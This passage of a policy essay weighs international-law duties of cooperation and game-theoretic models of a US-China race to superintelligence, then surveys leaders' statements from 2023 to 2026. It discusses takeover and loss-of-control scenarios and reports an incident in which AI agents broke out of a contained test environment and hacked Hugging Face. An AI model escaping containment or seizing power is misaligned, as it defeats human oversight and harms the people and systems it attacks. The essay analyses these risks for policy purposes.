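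His reading is more persuasive if it rests on what the court held about harm and cooperation. The court applied the duty to prevent environmental harm to the global climate, rejecting some governments' argument that the duty covers only direct damage across a border, such as a factory poisoning a neighbour's river. The duty is one of due diligence, so a state must do what it reasonably can to prevent harm but does not break the law simply because harm occurs. Due diligence can include taking precautions, assessing risks, and notifying and consulting other states. More capable states must do more. The court also held that customary international law obliges all states to cooperate in protecting the environment, whether or not they have joined the climate treaties.

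A similar standard for AI would burden the United States and China most, but the opinion does not create one. It concerns the environment, and the judges set a stringent standard partly because scientists had established the danger beyond dispute. Experts still disagree widely about the risk of losing control of AI. The court also accepted the precautionary approach as a guide in climate law, under which governments should not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A government could apply the same idea to AI, though no court has required it to.

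### A duty to cooperate without a treaty

Criddle and Fox-Decent argue that states must sometimes cooperate even without a treaty. They made this argument in an article, *Mandatory Multilateralism* (2019), and then at length in their book *Mandatory Cooperation Under International Law* (2026). It challenges governments' usual assumption that they may stay out of international cooperation unless they have agreed to it.

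Criddle and Fox-Decent's argument begins with sovereign equality, the principle that states have equal legal authority however unequal their power. Equals may not judge their own disputes with one another, just as a litigant may not also be the judge. A state treats another as a subordinate if it decides alone how to use powers that unavoidably affect matters under the other's authority. The two states must therefore work out a settlement together. Criddle and Fox-Decent apply this reasoning to four kinds of case in which no state has exclusive authority.

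| Category | Situation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsettled jurisdiction | The law has not settled which state has authority | A disputed territory |
| Concurrent jurisdiction | Several states may regulate the same conduct | A monopoly that trades in many countries |
| Jointly shared jurisdiction | States hold authority together over something none of them owns | The atmosphere |
| Rights conflict | One state's use of its rights interferes with another's rights | Pollution that crosses a border |

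In all four, states must investigate the problem, consult each other and negotiate in good faith, with proper regard for each other's rights. If negotiation fails, they must turn to a mediator, arbitrator, court or other third party. Criddle and Fox-Decent admit that, for climate change, this last step may still look more like a proposal than a description of existing law.

A dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over two pulp mills shows how much the duty can achieve. Uruguay authorised the mills on their shared river before it had finished consulting Argentina. In 2010 the International Court of Justice held that Uruguay had broken its duties to notify and negotiate under the two countries' treaty on the river. But the court let the only mill that had opened keep operating, because Argentina had not proved that it was causing serious pollution. In a later case the court held that states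 must assess projects that risk serious harm across a border, even if no treaty requires it. Draft rules from the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, give affected states no veto. If consultation fails, the state hosting the project may decide how to proceed but must take the other states' interests into account.

### Whether a dangerous AI project triggers the duty

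The book barely mentions AI. It lists economic upheaval from AI among the problems that states will struggle to solve alone, and its index has no entry for AI. Using the theory to judge a race for superintelligence therefore extends it. Criddle and Fox-Decent may never have made this extension themselves, and they might not accept it.

Suppose the United States is building a system in Texas that could escape control and kill people everywhere. American law clearly applies in Texas, so this is not a case of unsettled jurisdiction. Concurrent jurisdiction fits only part of the problem. *Extraterritorial Lawmaking* (Criddle and Fox-Decent, 2026) illustrates this category with competition law, and many governments could similarly regulate the same AI model once a company sells it in their countries, but the most dangerous system might never go on sale. The American rule requiring some overseas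 data centres to identify their end users also regulates what happens on other states' territory.

Jointly shared jurisdiction would be a strong basis if states had recognised the danger from AI as a common concern of humankind, as they did with climate change in a treaty that entered into force in 1994. Criddle and Fox-Decent rely partly on what states have declared in treaties, and no comparable treaty gives AI this status, though human survival is surely as common a concern as the atmosphere.

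The best fit is a conflict between the right of the United States to regulate industry on its own territory and Kenya's right not to suffer serious harm from activities there. The 1954 bomb test is a close parallel. The Americans had warned ships to stay out of a danger area of 50,000 square miles, but the explosion was more than twice as powerful as scientists had predicted and the wind shifted, so fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat outside the area. Builders of a superintelligence might also misjudge what they had made, and nowhere in the world would be far enough away to be safe.

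The International Law Commission's draft rules define risk to include a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of significant harm. On that definition, a small chance that an AI system will kill millions could be enough to require consultation.

The United States would then have to investigate the danger before it built the system, tell other governments what it found, and negotiate with them in good faith, not as a formality while its engineers finished the work. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China might count as consultation with one affected state, but nearly two hundred others would also have a claim to be heard, presumably through some common institution. If the talks failed, the president might still be allowed to go ahead, because the theory gives leaders a firm duty to consult and negotiate but a much less definite duty to stop.

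### Domestic jurisdiction and self-defence

A government could object that building AI at home is its own business. Criddle and Fox-Decent themselves require cooperation only where a state lacks exclusive authority, and almost everything a large country does affects people abroad. When the US Federal Reserve raises interest rates, businesses in poor countries go bankrupt, but few lawyers think it must first negotiate with those countries. If any effect abroad could trigger a duty to cooperate, states would have little domestic jurisdiction left.

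The natural reply is that higher interest rates harm foreigners' interests, while killing people violates their rights. This is convincing for an actual disaster, but less so for a disputed risk. The ban on serious cross-border pollution comes from a case about fumes from a Canadian smelter at Trail, British Columbia. In its 1941 decision, the tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of injury. The International Law Commission's draft rules also cover only harm from an activity's physical consequences. An AI system that attacked hospitals through the internet would probably cause physical harm eventually, but lawyers could argue for years about whether the rules apply.

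Criddle and Fox-Decent also claim to derive their theory from what states and courts do. By that standard, the lack of settled practice on dangerous AI counts against the extension. A lawyer defending it would have to start from more general rules. In 1949, for example, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British ships about mines in its waters. The court said that no state may knowingly let its territory be used against other states' rights.

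National security is a stronger objection. In Nicaragua's case, the court held that international law limits a state's armaments only where the state has accepted the limit. If AI is mainly a weapon, a president could say that its development needs nobody's approval, and that a state can hardly wait for a mediator while an enemy prepares to attack. In 1955 the American lawyers Myres McDougal and Norbert Schlei defended the hydrogen bomb tests as "lawful measures for security", and a government that feared a rival's AI could make a very similar argument.

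This is a good reason to let a threatened state move quickly and keep secrets. But a right to hold a weapon does not include a right to develop it in a way that endangers bystanders. When Australia and New Zealand sued France in 1973 over fallout from its tests in the Pacific, the court ordered France to avoid causing fallout on their territory until the case was over. France kept testing but later announced it would stop testing in the atmosphere, so the judges never decided whether the tests were legal.

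A state that pleads self-defence is also judging its own case. It has to do so in an emergency, but the United Nations Charter allows self-defence only "if an armed attack occurs", and only until the Security Council has acted. The Council offers little protection here, because the United States and China can each veto its decisions. Some lawyers argue that a state may act before an imminent attack, but a rival's lead in AI is not an attack, and most of the countries at risk do not threaten anyone.

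## Whether racing serves a leader's own citizens, from 2016

Even a leader who cared only about citizens would have a duty to race only if racing made those citizens better off. No theory of office can show that it does, because that depends on how valuable a lead is, how much danger a race adds and how a rival would respond. Since 2016 researchers have studied these questions with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They disagree, mostly because they make different assumptions about how dangerous a race is and how bad it would be to come second.

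### The 2016 model

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early and influential model, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. The teams differ in skill, and each decides how careful to be. Care slows a team down, so a less skilled team can win by being less careful. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI works safely, and if the AI fails, the disaster harms everyone.

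Teams take more risks when they have more competitors and when they care more about beating them. Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that information also adds to the danger, because a team that can see a rival just behind it will cut its safety work to stay in front. This complicates Sarah Kreps's argument (in Kreps and colleagues) that a more open race might be more stable. Openness could prevent a war that starts from a misjudgement and still lead to more accidents.

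The 2016 model does not address the leader's main question, whether to race at all, because every team in it is already racing. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) point out in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that the model omits the incentives that lead players to invest in the first place. It does show how much a team's risk-taking depends on hostility. At the highest level of hostility, a team minds a rival's success as much as a disaster that harms everyone, and it will take almost any risk to win. So a leader has to ask whether defeat would be as bad for citizens as such a disaster.

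### The case for racing in 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known modern case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that superintelligence would give its owner "a decisive economic and military advantage", and that China was still a serious competitor. He also feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence might last indefinitely.

Rendall and colleagues explain that Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a healthy lead partly so that it could use some of that time to make its systems safe at the most dangerous moment. He argued that a country only a few weeks ahead could not stop to check its work without risking its lead. A healthy lead would also let Washington negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

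In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out, and then criticise, two more arguments that supporters of such a programme can make. The first is that safe AGI could cure diseases and make people much richer, so every year of delay postpones those benefits. The second is that researchers may learn to control advanced AI mainly by studying it and using it as a research assistant, so slowing down would also slow the safety work.

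If all this is true, a leader who holds back gains little safety and may lose the country's independence. The argument also depends on somebody else racing now or soon, since otherwise there would be no hurry.

### The prisoner's dilemma and three revisions

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent this view as a prisoner's dilemma between two countries. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back and 2 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would have preferred 3.

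They then revise the payoffs in three steps. The table gives one country's payoffs at each step, and only their ranking is meant to matter.

| Version | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| The race is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| The prize is also smaller | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation also brings benefits | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

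The first revision lowers the payoff when both sides race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify five ways in which AI could kill 100 million people or do comparable harm. An AI with the wrong goals could seize power. People could use an obedient AI to dominate others, or a frightened rival could start a preventive war. A series of smaller shocks could bring down institutions, and competition could push people to gradually hand over power to AI systems. Technical safety research mainly addresses the first of these dangers. Preventing the others also requires laws and treaties, which take time to negotiate however fast the technology moves.

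A race would also make safety research less useful. A test that reveals a dangerous system helps only if someone can stop the project. Safety research may well need advanced systems, but if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a more powerful one replaces it.

Even so, the first revision leaves the dilemma in place. Racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does, so making a race more dangerous worsens the outcome without changing either side's choice.

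The second revision lowers the benefit of racing alone. AI may improve in such small steps that being one step ahead isn't enough to dominate a rival. The rival may also steal the leading system. As of 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate AI companies' security at level two or three out of five, where level five could stop a determined attack by a powerful state. A rival that feared defeat could also sabotage or even bomb data centres.

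They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true in the strict sense, because racing alone now brings no better result than both sides holding back. But on these numbers, racing is still better if the rival races and no worse if the rival holds back, so a leader who thought the rival might race would still race.

Only the third revision changes the advice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value of mutual restraint to 5, because countries could share safety research, agree on tests and reduce the danger of war. Each country now prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races, which game theorists call a trust dilemma. On these numbers, a leader should hold back if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the rival will too.

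Most of the argument therefore depends on whether cooperation can deliver what the 5 represents. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues, doubt that traditional arms control would work for AI, because its civilian and military uses look alike and inspectors would see too many secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies instead form a kind of cartel to enforce standards that make military systems recognisable. If neither approach worked, the third row of the table would describe the leader's choice better than the fourth.

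### The dangers that come with the prize

Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accept the main assumptions behind the case for racing and argue that those assumptions make a race extremely dangerous. One assumption is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, which would require its abilities to grow very suddenly and to overcome nuclear deterrence. The other is that governments understand this advantage and put their own survival first.

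A government that believed these things would see a rival's project as a threat to its existence. It might attack the project's data centres or chip factories before the work was finished, hoping the war would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman think a country could avoid this danger in only three ways. Its rivals might not know what superintelligence could do, but then it would have no reason to race them. It might keep the project secret, which would be hard because the buildings would be so large and use so much electricity. Or its rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be close and nobody would have the lead that Aschenbrenner wanted to use for safety.

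Spying makes the problem worse. A country loses its lead if a rival's spies can steal its AI system, but if they can't, the rival has more reason to attack.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a government would start a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it arrives, and neither the United States nor China would lightly attack a nuclear power. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A race could also lead to war less directly. It might push governments to let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons in a crisis. Governments can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so both sides might expect to win a war. The two countries also already risk a conflict over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

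James Fearon, also in Kreps and colleagues, argues that even AGI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared nuclear arsenal, because the attacker could never rehearse the attack and the defender could use decoys and move its weapons. If Fearon is right, coming second would be much less terrible than Aschenbrenner feared. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so a government might attack because it wrongly expected to lose its deterrent. A race could therefore endanger citizens even if AGI could not actually eliminate a rival's deterrent.

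Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage would make loss of control both more likely and worse, though they take no position on how likely it is. An AI that could defeat every army could also defeat the army of the country that built it, and the sudden growth needed for such an advantage would leave engineers little time to develop controls.

Winning could harm citizens even if the system did exactly what its operators wanted. A few officials or executives would control a system more powerful than the rest of the country, which would make a coup much easier. American citizens would then risk domination by people in their own country instead of by a foreign power. Katzke and Futerman add that a government would have to develop the system quickly and secretly to win, so the public would have little chance of holding its builders accountable in time.

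This argument is strong against anyone who expects superintelligence to be overwhelmingly powerful abroad and easy to manage at home. It has less force against a leader who expects steady, modest gains, because that leader is not relying on a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman show that the gains from winning and the dangers tend to grow together, but they give no probabilities, so they cannot show which is larger.

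### What to do if the rival races

The hardest case for a cautious leader is one in which the rival will race anyway. Abraham and colleagues built a deliberately neutral model of it for RAND, an American research organisation. Two countries each choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets a benefit *A* and the second gets *B*. A country that develops at the normal pace has a chance *x*, less than one half, of beating one that accelerates. If either accelerates, both bear a cost *c* for the extra danger. Accelerating against a cautious rival pays if:

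(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is the increase in the chance of winning multiplied by the value of coming first instead of second. If accelerating raises a country's chance from 50 to 70 per cent, and coming first is worth 10 units more than coming second, the country gains 2 units by accelerating. If the loss from the danger is smaller than that, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is larger, each would rather hold back as long as the other does.

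But however large *c* becomes, it remains an equilibrium for both countries to accelerate, so neither can do better by changing course alone. Once its rival has accelerated, a country bears all of *c* whether or not it accelerates too, so it may as well improve its chance of winning. Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will favour acceleration until countries share an understanding of the danger and can verify each other's actions.

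They also consider a longer contest, in which AGI could arrive in any round. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is probably some way off and steady development brings large benefits in the meantime, because each country can punish cheating in later rounds. If AGI arrives next month, there may be no later rounds. This suggests that a leader who wants an agreement should seek one early.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find more room for restraint. In their model, each of two states either races or pauses to make its system as safe as possible. The winner's system has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if that state raced, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers, and no chance if it paused. The results depend mainly on how much worse a catastrophe would be than defeat.

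Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and technological uncertainty is at the lower of the two levels the paper illustrates. Let the gap between victory and defeat be one unit. Under the paper's formulas, both states race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 units worse than defeat. If it is between 1.6 and about 8.9 units worse, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9 units, each should pause even if the other races.

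When one state is ahead, the best choice can differ for each side. Suppose the leading state would win nine times in ten if both paused, and a catastrophe would be 3 units worse than defeat. The leading state should pause whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard should race, because racing is its best chance of catching up. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome, which advocates of racing warn about, subversion. If a catastrophe were more than about 3.7 units worse than defeat, the laggard would pause too.

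### Why the models disagree

The RAND and moratorium models differ most in what one country's restraint can achieve. In the RAND model, a single racing country creates the whole danger. In the moratorium model, the danger comes only from the winner's system, so a careful country can still reduce it by winning. If the two countries are equally matched, pausing while the rival races lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 per cent. It also lowers the careful country's chance of winning from 50 to about 18 per cent, so a catastrophe has to be much worse than defeat before it makes sense to pause alone.

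The RAND assumption seems more realistic if the loser keeps developing its system. A careful winner would be safe from its own system, but a reckless rival could still finish a dangerous one a few months later. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model ends too soon to include this. The moratorium model is more realistic if the winner can use its lead to stop other projects or give them safer methods.

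The models also differ in how they compare defeat with disaster. Armstrong and his colleagues assume that a rival's victory can be as bad as a disaster, but that a disaster can never be worse than the most hated defeat. Roussel and colleagues allow it to be worse. This is surely right for citizens, since even a subjugated people may one day be freed.

None of these models shows whether restraint is possible in practice. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, but they expect it to grow as fear of losing control spreads. They cite polls in which 64 per cent of Americans said developers should not build superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This is evidence about voters in one country, and it does not show how a government would weigh the same danger against the fear of a rival.

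### Whether China is racing

In a trust dilemma, each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so American leaders need to know whether China is trying to reach superintelligence first. In July 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought that neither country was racing. Governments were investing fairly little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between the leading laboratories and countries, and developers were giving away many of their best models.

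By October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still found it far from clear that a race was under way. They saw neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and no sign in China's public statements or behaviour that it was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that American-associated actors had "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance. Much of the lobbying came from technology companies with a commercial interest in it. The US government was not consistently acting as if it were in a race either, since it had allowed Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

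Some evidence points the other way. In 2025 Alibaba's head, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. A company's plan is not national policy, but the Chinese government has a good deal of influence over its companies. Public evidence would also be a poor guide to a secret programme, though one on the largest scale would be hard to hide, for the same reasons an American one would be.

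The evidence supports treating a Chinese race as possible but unproven. If a president assumed that China was racing and had the United States race in response, that could cause China to race, because Chinese leaders would have less reason to believe that the United States would return their restraint. The president's assumption might then seem to have been correct from the start.

If a rival did start to race, a leader could still try to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence. States would begin with covert sabotage and cyberattacks, and would bomb data centres only as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time but are unsure whether it is wise. Developers could protect their data centres so well that only missiles would work,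 and a mistaken belief about what was inside one could then start a nuclear war. Better software would also eventually let developers use smaller data centres.

### An illustrative break-even point

Suppose, using invented figures, that racing raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent, and that losing would be a tenth as bad for its citizens as extinction. Racing then reduces the expected harm to citizens by 2 per cent of the harm from extinction (0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02). For a leader who counts only citizens, racing is worthwhile only if it adds less than 2 percentage points to the risk of extinction.

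This is the same comparison as in the RAND formula, with *c* as the added chance of extinction. The break-even point depends heavily on both inputs.

| Increase in the chance of winning | Losing is 1% as bad as extinction | 10% as bad | 50% as bad | Equally bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 0.05 points | 0.5 points | 2.5 points | 5 points |
| 20 percentage points | 0.2 points | 2 points | 10 points | 20 points |
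| 40 percentage points | 0.4 points | 4 points | 20 points | 40 points |

Each entry is the most extinction risk that racing could add before it harmed citizens on balance.

Katzke and Futerman give an example that belongs in the last column. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20 per cent chance that China will if it does not. A government that puts its own survival above everything might count Chinese dominance as equal to losing control, and would therefore take the gamble. But if the whole 20 per cent were a risk of Chinese dominance, and citizens thought dominance a tenth as bad as extinction, the break-even risk of losing control would fall to 2 per cent, and a 10 per cent risk would be a terrible gamble for them.

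The sum leaves out war, a coup at home and the rival's reaction, all of which make racing look worse. If there is an even chance that the rival speeds up too and cancels the advantage, the expected gain falls from 20 points to 10 and the break-even point falls from 2 to 1, even before counting the danger from the rival's own haste. If the rival is certain to match every move, racing gains nothing and any added danger is too much.

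Other omitted considerations favour racing. Citizens would get the benefits of AI sooner, which matters a great deal to someone with a fatal illness. And if the rival is more careless, beating it might prevent a catastrophe. Racing should be judged by its net effect on risk, which could even be a reduction if a country raced to a safe lead and then used it as Aschenbrenner hoped. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this would happen. The plan depends on China not attacking first and on the American government actually using its lead to improve safety.

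The sum also treats winning and losing as the only results, although two countries might both build AGI and continue to deter each other.

### Where loyalty and global safety conflict

When racing adds more danger than its benefits to citizens can justify, a leader who keeps racing fails the people who are supposed to benefit. The national interest then does not support the view that leaders have a duty to race, and a leader should stop racing whether they care only about their own citizens or about everyone.

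When the added danger is smaller, the interests of a leader's own citizens can conflict with those of the rest of the world. In the first example, racing that added 1 percentage point of extinction risk would still benefit Americans on balance, but it would also cause about 79 million more expected deaths in the rest of the world.

The size of the conflict depends on how outsiders see the two possible winners. A Kenyan who thought American and Chinese domination equally bad would gain nothing from an American victory, so any added risk would be against her interests. She and the American would disagree about every risk between 0 and 2 points. If a Chinese victory rather than an American one would harm her half as much as it would harm an American, she would accept up to 1 point, and they would disagree only about risks between 1 and 2. If she feared an American victory more, she would want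 the United States to slow down even if racing carried no risk of extinction.

A leader needs national partiality to defend racing only in this range, because below it racing benefits outsiders as well, and above it racing harms citizens too. The arguments of Nagel, McMahan and the fiduciary theorists about harming outsiders apply within this range.

### Acting while experts disagree

No leader knows the true figures. Kreps and colleagues disagree even about timing. In September 2025 Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. In the same collection, Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, the uncertain period that worries Kreps will be short whether or not anyone races, and there will be much less time to agree on limits.

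A leader should not simply follow the majority of advisers. Suppose most of them think racing would add half a percentage point of extinction risk, and a minority think it would add 8 points. In the first example, racing stops being worthwhile once the leader gives the minority more than a one-in-five chance of being right, because the expected added risk then exceeds 2 points (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 8 = 2). The leader would then have good reason to refuse to race, even if most advisers thought it worthwhile.

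Uncertainty about defeat can have the opposite effect. If losing had a one-in-five chance of being as bad as extinction, and would otherwise be a tenth as bad, it would on average be 28 per cent as bad as extinction. The break-even point would rise from 2 to 5.6 points. A leader who takes frightening predictions about AI seriously must therefore do the same with those about the rival.

But the two fears are connected. As Katzke and Futerman argue, an AI powerful enough to make defeat permanent is also the kind most likely to escape control. A leader should weigh the prize and the danger together in each scenario, rather than combine the hawks' view of what AI could do to an enemy with the optimists' view of how easily engineers could manage it. If AI gives its owner overwhelming power, both the prize and the danger are very large. If progress is gradual, both are smaller, and a country in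 second place can probably catch up.

It is unclear whether racing serves a leader's own citizens, but some policies are useful either way. Better protection against theft preserves a lead without speeding up the race. Safety research reduces the danger whoever wins, and a government can share the results, much as the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A leader can also offer to hold back if the rival does the same and allows inspection. A refusal would be evidence about the rival's intentions, and the leader could still speed up afterwards.

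Racing is harder to undo, because a rival that has started to race may not believe a later offer to stop. A prudent leader would therefore try these measures first, unless the rival was about to gain a lasting advantage. The leader would also decide in advance what evidence of such an advantage would justify speeding up.

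## How leaders have justified racing and restraint, 2023 to 2026

Politicians seldom mention role morality, but when they defend an AI policy they usually say whom it should benefit and which risks are worth taking. Their statements are evidence of how they understand their office, or at least of what they expect an audience to accept. They are much weaker evidence of motive, since a president may talk about China to please donors or about safety to please allies. They are also a poor guide to conduct, because a leader can promise caution long before having to act on it.

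### From Bletchley to *Winning the Race*

In November 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, warning that the most capable AI models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. The signatories wanted AI to be safe "for the good of all" and said that developers of the most powerful systems had an especially strong responsibility for safety, but they did not promise to limit development.

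Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, said in London the same day that leaders had a moral duty to protect the public from harm by AI. Her successor, J. D. Vance, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about opportunity and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He promised that the United States would stay ahead, that AI would help American workers, and that friendly countries could be partners. He warned mainly about heavy regulation and authoritarian governments' use of AI for surveillance and propaganda. The United States then declined to sign the summit's statement, which China signed.

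The president's constitutional powers and duties were the same in both years. If Harris and Vance both described them fairly, the president has a good deal of discretion about AI. But Harris or Vance may have been wrong, so their disagreement doesn't prove that the discretion exists.

In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race*, a plan with more than 90 federal policy actions. It described a race for "global dominance" in AI that the United States and its allies had to win, and it opened with a quotation from Trump demanding "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". This is very close to the duty-to-race view. The plan also included research on controlling AI systems and tests for national security risks. But one reason it gave for the research was that the armed forces cannot easily use systems whose behaviour they cannot predict, and a leader who cared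 only about winning could accept that reason.

Max Scott, a former American diplomat, objects in *Beyond the Space Race* that AI development has no finish line. He points out that the space race had clear milestones, such as reaching orbit or landing on the moon, whereas AI keeps improving and any lead may be brief. If so, a duty to win the AI race would be strange, because every lead would be a reason to seek a larger one and no president could ever finish carrying it out.

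Three days after the American plan, China's premier, Li Qiang, presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. In it the government called AI a potential "international public good", offered help to developing countries and asked for AI that people can control. Li also warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. But the plan set no limit on how fast China would develop AI, and its emphasis on national sovereignty would make outside inspections hard to arrange. In 2017 the government had set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

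Comparing the two plans directly probably exaggerates how differently the two governments understand their duties, because the White House was writing mainly for Americans and the Chinese government mainly for foreigners.

### Amodei's call to slow down

In the summer of 2026, a swarm of AI agents broke out of a contained environment during an OpenAI test run and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, responded by calling for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that a more capable swarm with similar aims could do catastrophic damage, and that AI was now helping to build its successors fast enough to outrun human control. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

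Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with their governments' help. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

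Amodei added that companies in democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, a condition that *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticises. If they slowed down more than that, he feared, the Chinese projects would run the safety risks that American companies were working to prevent, and could dominate democracies militarily if they succeeded. He agreed with the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who had called China getting ahead the country's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, June 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

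Amodei said that a Chinese lead would endanger "the United States and the world", so his argument does not depend on partiality toward his own country. Bauschard replies that Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it. A better model cannot produce drones without factories, minerals and trained engineers, and a country can lead in one kind of AI while trailing in another. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of treating AI as uncontrollable when he discusses safety but as a controllable weapon when he discusses China. This is a little unfair, since Amodei expects Chinese projects to risk losing control too. His contrast between careful Americans and careless Chinese is the weaker part of his case, because the Hugging Face attack came from an American company's agents, and he admitted that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

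The condition also limits how much safety work a lead allows. If American laboratories are eight months ahead, spend six of those months on safety work, and do not regain any of the lead, they have two months left for later systems, which may be more dangerous. Uncertainty about the size of the lead shortens the possible delay further. If intelligence agencies estimate the lead at between three and twelve months, a government determined never to fall behind could safely delay by only three. Amodei wrote that a coordinated strategy would not sacrifice the American lead, but this is true only if Chinese developers slow down as well or export controls hold them back.

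The leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within a day, according to *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* by Martin, a former Treasury official. Martin thought the companies faced a prisoner's dilemma, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted to slow down without assurance that the other would not take advantage. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked why the industry should be the one to decide whether to slow down. He noted that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

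Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026) relayed criticism in China's *Global Times* of the restrictions Amodei wanted. Both outlets are state media, so this is evidence of a public position more than of Chinese leaders' private views. But the criticism points to a difficulty, because measures that widen the American lead, and so make more room for safety work, also give China reason to expect to be dominated.

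### Trump's answers from September to November

Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump wrote that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX", in a post quoted in The Daily News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' claims 'conspiracy' against AI, data centers* (2026). He denied the danger rather than claiming a right to impose it, so the post is weak evidence of what he thinks his office would permit if the danger were real. It does raise the question of whether he had met his duty of care before dismissing a serious warning.

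Trump also considered himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Even someone who trusted his judgement could object that a personal guarantee ends when the president leaves office. People abroad would have to rely on it even though they could not check it or vote him out.

Trump gave a fuller justification at the UN General Assembly on 22 September. His speech opened with American jobs, household incomes and military power (Roll Call, *Factbase Transcripts*). He later rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and argued that whoever mastered it first would win (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). He said he did not want to stifle something that would be "bigger than the industrial revolution". But he also said "we have to be careful" and promised that the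 Department of Justice would watch AI closely (Xinhua, 2026, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*).

A week later Trump and the heads of six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies agreed to internal monitoring, outside reviews and board oversight of their most advanced systems. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" (webindia123, *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars*, 2026), but it created no legal duties (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026).

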